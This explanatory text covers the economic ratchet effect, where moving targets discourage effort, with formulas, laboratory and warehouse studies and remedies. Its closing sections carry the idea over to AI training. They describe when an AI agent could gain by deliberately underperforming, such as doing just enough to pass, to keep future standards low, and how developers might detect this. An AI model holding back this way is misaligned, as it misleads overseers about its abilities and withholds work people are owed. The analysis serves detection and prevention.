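| Years later | Rise in the target | Bonus lost, in today's value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| All later years together | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.80 |

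Each year's loss is (1 − λ)/(1 + r) times the one before, so the losses add up to bλ/(r + λ). Subtracting this from the immediate gain gives the value of the extra unit:

b − bλ/(r + λ) = b·r/(r + λ)

With these numbers, an extra unit of output is worth 0.2 to the firm, a fifth of the advertised bonus. The rises in the target add up to one unit, so the planner eventually takes back the whole bonus, and the firm gains only from having had the money earlier. If the target adjusted more slowly, with λ = 0.1, the extra unit would be worth 0.5. A firm that ignored the future would value it at the full 1.

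How far output falls depends on production costs. Suppose the cost of one more unit rises steadily, from almost nothing for the first unit to 1 for the hundredth. The firm produces 100 units with a fixed target but only 20 with the moving target, because the next unit would cost more than its net benefit of 0.2.

The bonus has the same form as rating = quality − standard, where the standard cancels out on average only if it doesn't depend on the agent's action. This condition holds within a single year, because the firm's output this year doesn't affect this year's target. It fails for a firm that plans further ahead, because this year's output helps set later targets.

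Weitzman-style targets can also fall after a bad year. A target that only rises penalizes an isolated success more heavily. If one extra unit raised the target by 0.4 forever, the firm would gain 1 now and lose 0.4 every year afterwards, a loss worth 4 today. The firm would do better to hide a good result that it couldn't repeat, though it would still gain from a lasting improvement.

### Hiding ability in the laboratory

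Later economists replaced the fixed rule with a planner who chooses each new target after seeing what the firm has revealed. Laffont and Tirole (1988) show that more capable firms may then produce the same amount as less capable ones, so that the planner cannot tell them apart. The planner would like to promise not to exploit what it learns, but they note that contracts are costly to write and circumstances are hard to foresee. The planner therefore keeps the discretion to change the terms.

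Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999), in *Gaming against Managers in Incentive Systems*, tested this with Chinese students and managers. Participants played either a firm, which knew its own productivity and chose an output level, or a planner, who saw the output and assigned an easy or a tough contract. Fréchette (2014), in *Experimental Economics Across Subject Populations*, reports that the study ran ten sessions with students and twelve with managers from the textile industry, and that each participant played 36 games, switching roles after every six.

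At standard pay, pooling at output level 2 earned an expected 30 yuan per game. Some students and all the managers played for five times as much, or 150 yuan. An associate professor earned 1,200 yuan a month at the time.

At first, most firms chose the output that would have been best for them if the planner had already known their productivity. Planners gave easier contracts to firms that produced at levels 1 to 3 than to those that produced more. With experience, more of the highly productive firms cut their output, mostly to level 2, but a sizable share still had not done so in the last 12 games. Higher pay made students playing firms hold back sooner, but by the end it made no difference.

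Some sessions described the game in neutral terms, while others referred to productive firms and tough contracts. The realistic wording did not change how students playing firms behaved, but it led managers to hold back more in the later games. Although the managers dealt with such targets at work, they took time to apply what they knew.

In a laboratory study, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) found a substantial ratchet effect when firms and workers could not choose whom to deal with. The effect nearly disappeared when either side had to compete. A worker with another offer can leave a firm that tightens its terms, and a worker competing for a scarce job risks losing it if holding back makes them look less able.

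### Warehouse workers who overlooked the catch

Workplace evidence suggests that many people do not look ahead in this way. In *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023) ran two experiments with a firm whose warehouse workers fulfil customer orders. Bonuses depended on a worker's speed relative to a target rate. In the main experiment, the researchers randomly assigned some of 1,294 new workers to a scheme in which working faster now would raise their target later.

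Their model predicted that workers who fully understood the scheme would reduce their effort by at least 5.5%. The workers reduced it by 0.1%, which was not statistically significant. Among those with the most time to learn, or the most to gain by slowing down, the reduction was only about 0.5%. Effort had risen by 12.5% when the firm added bonuses with fixed targets to hourly wages, so the workers did respond to money. In a second experiment, with 1,447 workers over ten months, the reduction was 1.0%.

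Abeler and colleagues then gave workers from the same warehouse an online task with either a complex or a simple version of the incentive. The complex version described the scheme through target rates, included random variation, and made current effort affect the pay for later effort. When asked for the best strategy, 19% of workers given the complex version mentioned the effect on future pay, compared with 44% of those given the simple version. Workers given the simple version held back nearly as much as the model predicted. Those who noticed the incentive online had also responded more to it in the warehouse. Fear of dismissal played no part in the online task, so it is unlikely to be the only reason the warehouse workers kept up their speed.

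High-level managers presumably understand their targets better, but they may not need to hold back. In *The Ratchet Effect*, Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2022) found that managers who performed well tended to regard their next targets as less difficult. This tendency was stronger where managers knew more than their superiors about future performance and where long-term promises were more credible. In the 2024 published version, they also argue that earlier statistical tests could show a ratchet effect where none existed. A target that rises after a good year may have risen by less than managers' ability to meet it, so the rise alone doesn't show that they are being discouraged.

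### Promises, prices and groups

The most direct remedy is to fix the target in advance, which sets λ to zero in the formula and restores the full bonus. The planner then can't use what it learns to adjust the target. If the firm finds a much cheaper way to work, the planner must keep paying bonuses for output that has become easy, and if conditions worsen, the target may become impossible to reach.

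The planner could instead raise the bonus. With λ = 0.4 and r = 0.1, it would have to offer 5 per unit to make an extra unit worth 1. Freixas and colleagues likewise find that to get firms to reveal their capacity, the planner must pay more for output than would be best if it had only one year to consider.

A planner who deals with many firms may find it easier to keep a promise. In the model of *Turning the Ratchet* (2024), every agent can see when the principal, who sets the terms, breaks a promise to one of them. Agents who have not yet revealed their ability can then punish the principal. This threat protects agents who have already revealed theirs, but only while some others have not.

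An employer could also base each target on a group's average output. If ten people share a target, one person's extra unit raises the average by only a tenth of a unit, so the later loss in the example falls from 0.8 to 0.08. But the group could still agree to work slowly, and the shared target would be too hard for some members and too easy for others.

The same reasoning applies to raters whose expectations come from using many AI models. Visitors to Chatbot Arena became stricter partly through experience outside the site, so a single model that gave worse answers could have done little to keep their standards low.

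### When an AI agent would have a reason to hold back

The usual kind of training makes an agent act like the firm that ignores the future. If the agent writes the strong draft from the earlier example and gets +3, the algorithm makes that draft more likely. It does not subtract the lower ratings that may follow next month, when the rater expects more, because it credits those ratings to the drafts the agent writes then. This kind of training therefore creates no incentive to protect future rewards, however closely the rater's standard follows the agent's work.

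An agent has an incentive to hold back if it learns from its total reward over a period in which the standard can change. For tasks with several steps, the Q value described earlier is such a total. In a long session with one trainer, it could include the effect of good work now on the trainer's strictness later. The algorithm would still have to encounter that pattern often enough to learn it. Cooper and Kagel's participants had the rules explained to them, and many still needed a good part of the 36 games to learn to hold back.

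Even a model that wasn't trained on long-run totals might hold back if it understood that its outputs would influence later training and cared about the result. Researchers have found that AI models can deliberately underperform in some circumstances, but this is a ratchet effect only if the model does it to keep later standards low.

Looking ahead also isn't enough to make a firm hold back under the simple bonus rule. An extra unit is still worth 0.2 to the firm, which holds back only if producing the unit costs more than that. Similarly, if writing a better draft has no downside for an agent, even a farsighted agent should write the best one it can. Developers sometimes create a downside without meaning to, for example by penalizing long answers or large departures from a reference model. An improvement that would be worth the penalty under a fixed standard may not be worth it when the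 standard moves.

With yes-or-no ratings, an agent can gain from holding back even if extra effort is no burden to it. A draft that just passes gets the same reward today as an excellent one, and it may keep tomorrow's pass mark lower. A farsighted agent therefore has a reason to do only just enough to pass, whether the mark depends on a rater's changing expectations or on a formula such as a percentile schedule.

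### Consistent ratings and missing work

A planner can cause a ratchet effect even when it applies a published rule correctly. Better output always earns more than worse output in the same year, and anyone who knows the rule can reconstruct every target. The loss is the goods that the firm could have made but didn't. By contrast, when a reward model learns from contradictory labels, an agent may be trained in the wrong direction even if it is doing its best, whether or not it has foresight.

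The two problems therefore need different repairs. Recording when ratings were given, or having raters score archived outputs again, can't recover good work that the agent never produced. Comparing an agent's current drafts with one another helps with both problems, because the rater's strictness cancels out. But comparing them with the agent's past drafts would restore the incentive to hold back, since a poor draft now would be easier to beat later.

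To detect holding back, a developer has to change what the agent stands to lose by doing well. One way is to give it similar tasks under two conditions, with scores that affect later standards in the first and have no further effect in the second. Better work in the second condition would suggest that the agent was holding back in the first to protect its future rewards. The test works only if the agent believes that the second set of scores will have no further effect. If the developer later uses those scores to raise the standard, the agent will be harder to convince next time.
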